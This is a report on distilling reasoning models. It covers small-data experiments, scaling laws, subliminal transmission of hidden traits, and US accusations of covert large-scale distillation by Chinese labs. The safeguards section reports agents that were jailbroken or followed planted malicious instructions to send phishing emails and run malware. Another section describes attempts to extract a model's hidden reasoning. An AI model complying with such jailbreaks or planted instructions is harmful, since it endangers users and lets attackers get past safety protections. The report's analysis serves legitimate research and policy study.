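Outside groups quickly repeated the basic result, mostly on Qwen models of the same size. NovaSky's Sky-T1, which cost under $450 to train, was trained on 17,000 examples written by QwQ-32B-Preview. Bespoke Labs used the same number from R1. OpenThoughts, a collaboration of university and industry researchers, published about 114,000 R1 traces, then 1.2 million written mostly by a later QwQ model.

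Muennighoff and colleagues, a group centred on Stanford, instead looked for the smallest training set that would work. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from maths competitions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7-billion-parameter version could already solve. From the roughly 24,000 left, they picked 1,000 that covered 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one four-hundredth of the oversight threshold in the strictest proposed treaty.

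The resulting model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, up from 26.7%. A week later the group had R1 rewrite the traces for the same 1,000 questions and trained a new model, s1.1, which did better.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 817 examples. They began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small Qwen maths model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger models, including R1, solved too easily. They collected official solutions where these existed and added others. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, about 30 points above the 26.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for the undistilled Qwen model. The paper reports a larger gain, from 6.5%, because it compares the result with an earlier model trained on a far larger set of ordinary maths solutions.

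| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, undistilled | – | – | 26.7 | – | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | – | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | – | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | R1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
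| LIMO | mixed sources | 817 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Small differences in this table mean very little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one place and at 58.3% in another, a difference of about four problems. They also found that the same model can score differently when run twice with the same settings. Two long traces may match for thousands of tokens, then differ in one token and end in different answers.

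Even so, s1.1 roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model on three of the four tests with 1/800 as many training examples. On the fourth, AIME 2024, the comparison depends on which of the two figures is right. None of these tests covers programming, which made up about a quarter of DeepSeek's examples and very little of the Stanford group's. The smaller set may therefore have produced a model with a narrower range of skills, which these tests would not detect.

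### What a thousand examples can and cannot prove

One thousand worked problems are too few to teach a 32-billion-parameter model competition maths. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model learned the maths in pretraining, from trillions of tokens of text, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. Ye and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis that the number of examples a model needs depends much more on how complete its knowledge already is and how well the examples demonstrate the method than on how difficult the task is.

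The 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47.0% on AIME through reinforcement learning without a teacher, close to s1's 50.0%, so it must have had most of that ability already. The correctness of the teacher's answers also mattered surprisingly little. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions to its reasoning questions, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong ones too, and only 53.6% of the answers in their set were correct. A student that improves this much from such data is probably learning to work at length and check itself, since it can't be learning the solutions.

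Some of the gain also came from making the model think for longer after training. Whenever s1 tried to finish its reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait", which made it continue. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", s1 counted two and tried to stop, but after the added "Wait" it reread the question and found the third. This method raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, though the benefit levelled off after about six interruptions. The undistilled Qwen model could not catch up with s1 even when it voted over 64 attempts. Distillation seems to have made extra thinking time useful to the student.

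The activation theory doesn't fully explain these results, because the choice of teacher matters. Switching from Gemini to R1 on the same 1,000 questions raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Sky-T1 and the Bespoke Labs model were trained on equally many examples, and the one with the stronger teacher scored 20 points higher on AIME 2024. If the examples only activated a skill the student already had, any competent teacher should work about equally well. R1's traces may demonstrate careful work more clearly, which would fit a modified version of the theory, or R1 may have passed on methods the student lacked. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

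The choice of questions mattered about as much as the teacher. When the Stanford group picked 1,000 questions at random from its pool, the student scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. When it picked them only for variety of subject, the student scored 26.7%, the same as the undistilled model. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%, which the group estimated was between 13 points worse and 20 points better than training on its chosen 1,000. The whole pool took 394 GPU-hours to train on, and the chosen 1,000 took 7.

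The figure of 1,000 examples understates how much the group used its teacher. Gemini had to answer all 59,000 questions before anyone could pick the best thousand, so a provider counting requests would have seen 59,000. A distiller could send far fewer requests by choosing the questions first, but that wouldn't work with this group's selection method, which depended partly on the length of Gemini's traces.

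The results from small training sets also depend heavily on the base model. The groups that used only 1,000 examples started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained on a great deal of maths. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model was trained on 800 times as many examples and reached only 28.9%. A state under a training cap would therefore probably find a good base model harder to replace than the examples.

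### Why an open teacher mattered

OpenAI's o1 had shown in September 2024 that long reasoning worked, but outsiders could not easily learn from it. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that o1 hid its reasoning steps from users, while R1 showed all of them. Anyone using R1 could therefore collect its reasoning as well as its answers.

R1's licence and weights removed the other obstacles. DeepSeek released the model under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, does not forbid using a model's output to train a competitor. Because the weights are public, no provider could count a distiller's requests or cut them off. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the time *Nature* published the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The same article reports that training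 R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, and anyone who distils R1 benefits from that spending while paying only to run it.

The Stanford group built its first dataset through Google's API, but when it tried to test Gemini on the exam problems, the API kept returning what Google calls a "recitation error" instead of answers. The researchers typed all thirty AIME problems into Gemini's website by hand and skipped the two longer tests. With R1, by contrast, they could replace every trace in their dataset within a week of publishing. They also tried Claude 3.7, a closed model from Anthropic, as a teacher and report that it did worse than R1, though they give no figures.

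For this skill, the best teacher anyone tried was a model that nobody could restrict. Most of the projects that showed this were American but used Chinese teachers and base models. Limits on access to American models would not have affected them, except for the Stanford group's first dataset.

### What small distilled models reach in 2026

The scores from early 2025 are now well out of date. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (January 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned from a teacher's written responses, the simplest kind of distillation. It scored 83.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 49.6% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

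The 4-billion-parameter model also beat Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model eight times its size, which scored 72.9%. The smaller model's developers report that it did better on programming too. More training data does not explain the result, since a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on 30 million examples scored lower, at 78.2%. The developers of the 4-billion-parameter model credit its lead to more efficient use of the teacher's responses. These are the developers' own figures, and AIME 2025 had been public for almost a year by then, so some of its problems may have been in the training data.

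*VibeThinker-3B* (June 2026) makes a similar claim for a model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers compare it with the leading reasoning models and say it reaches the first tier on many tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as maths and programming. Their claim is about how small a capable model can be, whatever the training method. They also say it does not match the leading general-purpose models in broad knowledge or in following open-ended instructions.

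## How much of the teacher's ability does the student get, and what is lost?

Distilled models lose fairly little of the teacher's ability in competition maths but much more of its factual knowledge, and their losses on long tasks are hard to judge. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes distillation more broadly as passing on skills "with minimal performance loss". But the developers of VibeThinker-3B admit that their small model lacks the broad knowledge of the leading ones, and researchers found the same gap in 2023, soon after people began copying ChatGPT by training open models on its answers.

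### The 2023 warning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted on the web. In blind comparisons, crowd workers judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More training data didn't improve these scores.

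The copies had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the undistilled model also wrote one 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question matched in this way 83% of the time, so the copy had almost nothing left to learn about when to write lists. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the undistilled model to 98% for that copy. In one example, when asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the copy opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was wrong throughout.

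The group also tried copying a single skill. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 after training on the broad mix of conversations. The group then had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test and trained the model on those instead. It scored 27 against ChatGPT's 31, closing about two-thirds of the original gap.

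Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use that ability. They expected better base models to help far more than extra imitation data.

### What reasoning traces changed

R1's students improved by tens of points on hard tests, which the 2023 copies never did. The obvious difference is that R1's students trained on reasoning traces, while ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly left out the reasoning. But DeepSeek also used more data, checked the answers to its reasoning questions, and started from stronger base models. Its 800,000 examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the largest set of 2023. These two projects alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the traces.

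An experiment in *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a trace can convey without any training. A weaker model received the first tenth of a stronger model's trace on a problem, then the first two tenths, and so on. In one version it had to answer at once. On recent AIME problems, 94.5% of its first successes then came only when the trace had already stated the answer, so it was just copying the answer. In the other version it could continue reasoning from where the trace stopped. Half the trace was then often enough, and 88% of its first successes came before the answer appeared.

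The same experiment gave a different result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies on knowledge. The weaker models' scores already differed before they saw any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until they had seen most of it. Their own knowledge mattered more on this test than the reasoning in the trace.

### Tracing the student's sentences

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines more directly what distillation adds, by tracing the origin of the sentences a student writes on new problems. It studies two of DeepSeek's own distilled students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a later version of the LIMO model by Ye and colleagues. The researchers had each student answer AIME 2024 and GPQA questions, split its answers into sentences, and ran them through the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student.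 They measured how likely each model was to write a sentence by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the sentence's tokens.

For a sentence such as "let me check this for n = 3", the method credits the teacher if the teacher's figure is 0.8 and the undistilled student's is 0.3, and credits the student if the figures are reversed. If the two figures are close but the distilled model's is clearly different, usually higher, then the teacher and the undistilled student could both already write the sentence, and distillation has changed how likely it is. Liu and colleagues call these boosted sentences.

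On average, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output at any given point in an answer, so the students did not revert to their old behavior on new questions. The 70% does not measure what the teacher contributed, though, because it includes boosted sentences, which the students could already produce before distillation.

Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the student was analysing the question and planning. In both DeepSeek students, they were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the LIMO model, correct answers contained more boosted sentences in the later stages, but in the two smaller DeepSeek students, wrong answers contained more. Distillation apparently strengthens any student habits that resemble the teacher's, including some that a small model can't use well.

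These are correlations, and a student may simply write more like its teacher on problems it finds easy. To test for a causal link, the researchers took questions the teacher had answered several times and trained the student on the response with the most teacher sentences instead of one picked at random. In each of four sets of students and teachers, this raised the average score on four maths tests by a small amount, between 1.7 and 2.5 points. None of the students had more than 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues say the question is open for larger ones.

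### What governs how much transfers

*Distillation Scaling Laws* describes a large controlled experiment, mostly by researchers at Apple. They trained students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch to match the token probabilities of teachers of various strengths. They measured each model by its average loss per token on ordinary text, where lower is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 10%.

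Their main relation is

L(student) = L(teacher) + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters except G are constants fitted to the experiments. The bracket measures how badly the student copies. It shrinks as the student grows or sees more data, with diminishing returns on both, and a student with unlimited size and data would end up exactly level with its teacher. The teacher's own size and training matter only through its loss, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students.

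The factor G captures a less obvious effect:

G = L(teacher)^(−c₀) × [1 + (L(teacher) / (d₁ × L(alone)))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here L(alone) is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are positive constants. As the teacher improves, its loss falls, which lowers the first term of the main relation but raises G. For a weak enough student, the rise in G outweighs the fall in the first term, so a better teacher produces a worse student. The researchers call this the capacity gap. They also saw it in the runs, where the student's predictions were further from the teacher's when the teacher was better. The best teacher for a small student is therefore often one of intermediate strength, and a stronger student can use a stronger teacher.

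The law predicted the students' losses to within about 1%. It also implies that ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough compute, and that larger students need more compute to reach that point. But it covers students trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities over English web text, so its constants don't apply to a distiller who buys text through an API and fine-tunes a finished base model. Lower loss on web text also doesn't necessarily mean a higher exam score.

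The best evidence for that position comes from students that learned from written traces. Liu and colleagues report results for several of these students, each trained on one randomly chosen response per question. GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher in two of the rows below, is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

| Student before distillation | Teacher | Training questions | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
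|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | R1 | maths and code collection | 44.4 | 33.3 | 91.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | R1 | maths and code collection | 55.1 | 39.9 | 91.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GPT-OSS-120B | 10,000 science questions | 24.2 | 24.6 | 85.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | GPT-OSS-120B | maths and code collection | 75.9 | 62.5 | 93.6 | 64.0 |

Doubling the student's size added about 11 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on MATH-500, where both students were already above 90%. The student in the third row, trained on science traces, scored 20 points lower on AIME 2024 than the same base model trained on maths traces, but it also had a different teacher and probably a different amount of data.

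The student in the fourth row has the same number of parameters as the one in the first and was trained on questions from the same collection, but it scores 31 points higher on AIME 2024. Its teacher is newer, and the student started from a model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned instead of the base model. The experiment wasn't designed to separate those two causes. Some of the 75.9% was probably there before distillation, but the table doesn't include the students' earlier scores.

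How varied the training data should be depends on what the distiller wants. The 2023 copies got worse at factual questions when trained on a broad mix of conversations and better when trained on a narrow set. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often (CNAS, 2026). This helps a developer who needs one skill, but it is a heavy burden for one who wants to copy the whole model.

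### Maths, facts and unfamiliar problems

Maths and programming skills transfer best. The largest Qwen model distilled from R1 closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME 2024, measured from the rough baseline in the last section, and came within 9 points of R1 on LiveCodeBench. In both subjects a program can check the answers, and the base model's pretraining data already included a lot of relevant material.

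Facts transfer worse, because a trace about one question contains few of the facts another question needs. The same student closed only 58% of the gap on GPQA. The 2023 figures are still the clearest evidence on bare recall, but they may exaggerate the problem because they come from weak base models and from answers without traces. Even so, to give a student a million facts, the teacher still has to write them down, and the student has to train on the text. A distiller who wants facts is usually better off letting the model look them up.

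A student's performance on problems unlike its training data is harder to assess, because one has to know what that data contained. In a suggestive comparison, Cheng and colleagues measured how well the models in their study did without help, including DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, whose training examples were nearly all maths, programming and general requests.

| Model | Recent AIME problems (%) | MMLU-Pro, knowledge (%) | ZebraLogic, logic puzzles (%) |
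|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B student | 36.7 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 75.6 | 90.2 |

In a ZebraLogic puzzle, a model must use a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and owns which pet, and it must fill in the whole grid correctly. The Llama student is close to Qwen3-1.7B on knowledge and within 9 points of it on maths, but 37 points behind on the puzzles, even though it has almost five times as many parameters. One would expect this pattern if the student had learned to reason about the kinds of problem in its examples but had only partly learned to reason in general. The evidence is weak because the Qwen3 models are newer and were trained differently, and Alibaba may well have trained them on logic puzzles. The researchers also used only a subset of each test.

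### Long tasks with tools

In an agentic task, a model uses tools over many steps. It might search a large program for a bug, edit some files, run the tests and try again. AI companies increasingly sell this kind of work, but there is less evidence on how well distillation transfers this ability than there is for other abilities.

Transfer is likely to be worse on long tasks, because a student's errors can compound over more steps. If a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time. A student that is right 97% of the time completes it about 22% of the time. Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so errors do less damage than this in practice, but a student that looks nearly as good as its teacher on single questions could still be far behind on long tasks. However, software comes with tests, which should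 help transfer because a distiller can discard failed attempts automatically, as with maths.

The available measurements compare finished models and provide little evidence about distillation itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was behind the leading American models on agentic cyber and software engineering tasks. These included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were already older models by then. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier overall.

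Then, in July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, had general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The gap was six months in general ability and four in cyber, so long technical tasks no longer look like a special weakness of Chinese open-weight models. The comparison can't show how well agentic skill passes from teacher to student, because these developers also use large amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. An experiment like DeepSeek's, with one base model trained with and without a teacher and then tested on long software tasks, would give much better evidence.

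### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the model being copied roughly sets an upper limit on its copies. The scaling law is in a sense consistent with this, because it adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss and so never predicts that a student will do better than its teacher. In the experiments, though, some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers. The researchers compare this to earlier findings that a strong learner can do better than the weak model that trains it.

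A distiller can also get round the limit. The simplest way is to discard the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher solves a problem on four attempts out of ten and the developer trains the student on only those four, the student may solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does. Using several teachers can also help. DeepSeek distils more than ten specialist models into one final V4 model, which can be more useful than any of them without beating the maths specialist at maths.

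Reinforcement learning is probably the strongest of these methods because it needs no teacher, so a teacher's ability doesn't limit it. But it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used. If distillation first raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to about 81%. Distillation should therefore make later reinforcement learning much more productive.

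So the claim holds for a student that only imitates a single teacher, and mostly only as an average over many tasks. It is a poor guide to what a laboratory can do if it distils first and then continues with its own training. How far that further training can go depends on how much computing power the laboratory has.

### Refusals and safeguards

Developers such as OpenAI train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with an attack. A student learns these refusals from the teacher's text as it learns any other behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies gave less toxic answers the more ChatGPT data they trained on, because the copies learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The researchers counted this as one of the benefits of imitation, since a developer with a good base model could get a polite and fairly harmless assistant without paying people to write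 examples.

A student learns the teacher's refusals only if the distiller includes them in the training data. Maths and programming prompts give the teacher little to refuse, and the distiller can delete any refusals that do appear. The student then learns the teacher's skills but few of its refusals. Whether it refuses a dangerous request depends on its base model and on any safety training its developer adds.

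CAISI's tests suggest that some developers have added few safeguards. In September 2025, NIST published results for R1-0528, a later version of R1 and the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some harmful requests but allowed help with developing cyber attacks.

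These tests measure how carefully each company trained its model and can't separate that from any loss through distillation. But DeepSeek also used R1-0528 as the teacher for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen student that Liu and colleagues studied, and a student can't learn strong refusals from a teacher with weak ones.

The restrictions a developer adds need not resemble the teacher's. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

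### Hidden traits

Some traits pass from teacher to student even when nobody could find them in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies could pass in the same way, which worried the researchers more. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers cautioned that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that they did not know how the signal travels.

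The original experiments worked when teacher and student were the same underlying model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. A simplified calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose the teacher is the base model with its weights moved by a small amount δ, which made it like owls. On any text, its output then differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix recording how the output responds to each weight. One training step on the teacher's output moves a student that starts from the same base by an amount proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

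δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

and a square can't be negative. Training on the teacher's numbers therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and nothing guarantees the direction. A forum post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, accordingly describes the shared model as a key limitation of the original result.

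Later work has questioned how robust the effect is even when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues had used it in their experiments on open-weight models. Nief and colleagues found that the hidden trait passed to the student only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training, when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13%.

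In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute that the effect requires a shared base or LoRA. They got it when training all the weights of a small model, and also between models that differed in size or design, though there it was far weaker. They counted a run as a success if the student's liking for the chosen animal was higher than in every control run. With the same base, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. The figures were 18% and 1.9 points between two sizes of the same family, and 14% and 2.5 points between two different families. A few runs did much better, up to 44.8 points across sizes, so a different base reduces the risk without removing it. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and most had 160 million parameters.

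A Chinese laboratory that distils Claude into its own base model should therefore pick up few hidden traits, though it will still get any habits visible in the text. The risk is greater when a company distils its own models into one another. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation passed on preferences more consistently than training on numbers generated by the teacher. A few hundred pieces of text, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. The preference could only have come from the teacher's scores, because the student had written the text itself and the researchers had removed any mention of the preferred animal. A company therefore could not have detected the preference by reading the training text.

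## Who is accused of distilling American models, and how good is the evidence?

Between January 2025 and September 2026, American companies and officials accused at least seven Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The evidence is fairly good that people at several of these companies collected large amounts of output through disguised accounts, although only the accusers hold the records. The evidence that this output trained a particular model is weaker, and the claim that the Chinese government knew is an inference. The strongest public evidence is in papers by Chinese researchers who describe training on the outputs of American models, but most of those projects are small.

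### Twenty months of accusations

OpenAI made the first accusation, against DeepSeek, after R1's low cost shocked the industry in January 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI published no figures. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke publicly about the matter the same month, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

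In a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide their location and harvest ChatGPT's answers, Fox News reported. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said the employees had developed these methods themselves. On the same day, Google said it had seen more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning and attributed them to private companies and state-aligned actors.

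Anthropic published the first detailed counts on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, covering reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and finding inoffensive ways to handle politically sensitive questions. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and multi-step tool use. MiniMax's 13 million were mostly about programming by agents. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a laboratory there could use it only through a reseller or by concealing its location.

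The US government began making the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a memo in which Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. PC Gamer quotes the passage. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the government accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's model to build K3. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that officials also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American export controls bar it from having.

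Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of running the "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic's models, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. These figures come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", the NSA announced. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies'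 strategy and listed 18 American models they said Moonshot had distilled.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the allegations against the others. Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 outputs to improve Qwen at customer service and agentic work. The agencies linked MiniMax's collection to its M2 model, and StepFun's to the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. They said Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

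Two days later Anthropic reported disrupting distillation by seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. It now attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a Reuters story in Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July and tried to make ChatGPT's models reveal reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. It says OpenAI shut the campaign down by 28 July and that nobody had broken into OpenAI's servers or databases.

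### What the providers counted

The published counts run from thousands to more than a hundred million, and the providers did not all count the same thing.

| Accused | Accuser | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | – | – |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds | – |
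| MiniMax | Anthropic | reported February 2026 | over 13 million | – | – |
| These three together | Anthropic | reported February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | May to July 2026 | over 151 million, nearly 3 million a day at peak | over 3,500 | about 860 a day at peak |
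| Moonshot and possibly others | OpenAI | 24 and 25 July 2026 | up to 16,000 | over 4,000 users | about 4 |

Exchange counts are hard to compare because some tasks take many more exchanges than others. A maths question takes one exchange and yields a complete worked solution, but an agent fixing a bug sends a new request after each step, so a single task can take dozens. If MiniMax's tasks averaged 50 exchanges, its 13 million exchanges would come to 260,000 tasks, which is much closer to DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

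Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba can't be added together, because both cover May and early June. Even if the second count includes every exchange in the first, it has at least 122 million more. Either the traffic more than tripled after 5 June or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. At the peak, each account sent about one request every 100 seconds, day and night. No one types requests that steadily, so the rate is good evidence of automation. It is weak evidence of distillation, because a programming agent could easily send requests at the same rate.

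OpenAI's figure for Moonshot is much smaller than these, but it covers only requests that used a particular technique for exposing hidden reasoning. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. The Berkeley model Sky-T1 was trained on 17,000 reasoning traces, so 16,000 successful requests could make a useful training set.

The agencies cite "billions of tokens". For comparison, DeepSeek trained its distilled models on a dataset of about 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion is roughly what a laboratory needs to fine-tune one model thoroughly.

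### Who sent the requests

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns to a laboratory "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. The data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and the campaign's timing fitted the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people doing the same things on their platforms.

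If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is strong, especially where it identifies individual employees. But Anthropic has published no logs, names or samples of the traffic, only one prompt that approximates those it saw. No independent investigator has reported checking the records. Intermediaries hide the customers, so outsiders can't test the claim by investigating them either.

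These intermediaries also make the counts less certain. Chinese users often reach American models through what the agencies call "transfer stations", resellers that relay requests to a provider and obscure who sent them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so counting every request from such accounts would include ordinary ones. Anthropic says the volume, repetition and narrow focus of the requests set distillation apart, but it hasn't said how many ordinary requests its method would wrongly include.

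OpenAI was more cautious about Moonshot. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that the company linked a core of the activity to people connected with Moonshot, but could not determine whether all the operators belonged to one group. Each user sent only about four requests at the peak, which probably explains why OpenAI could not be sure about the rest.

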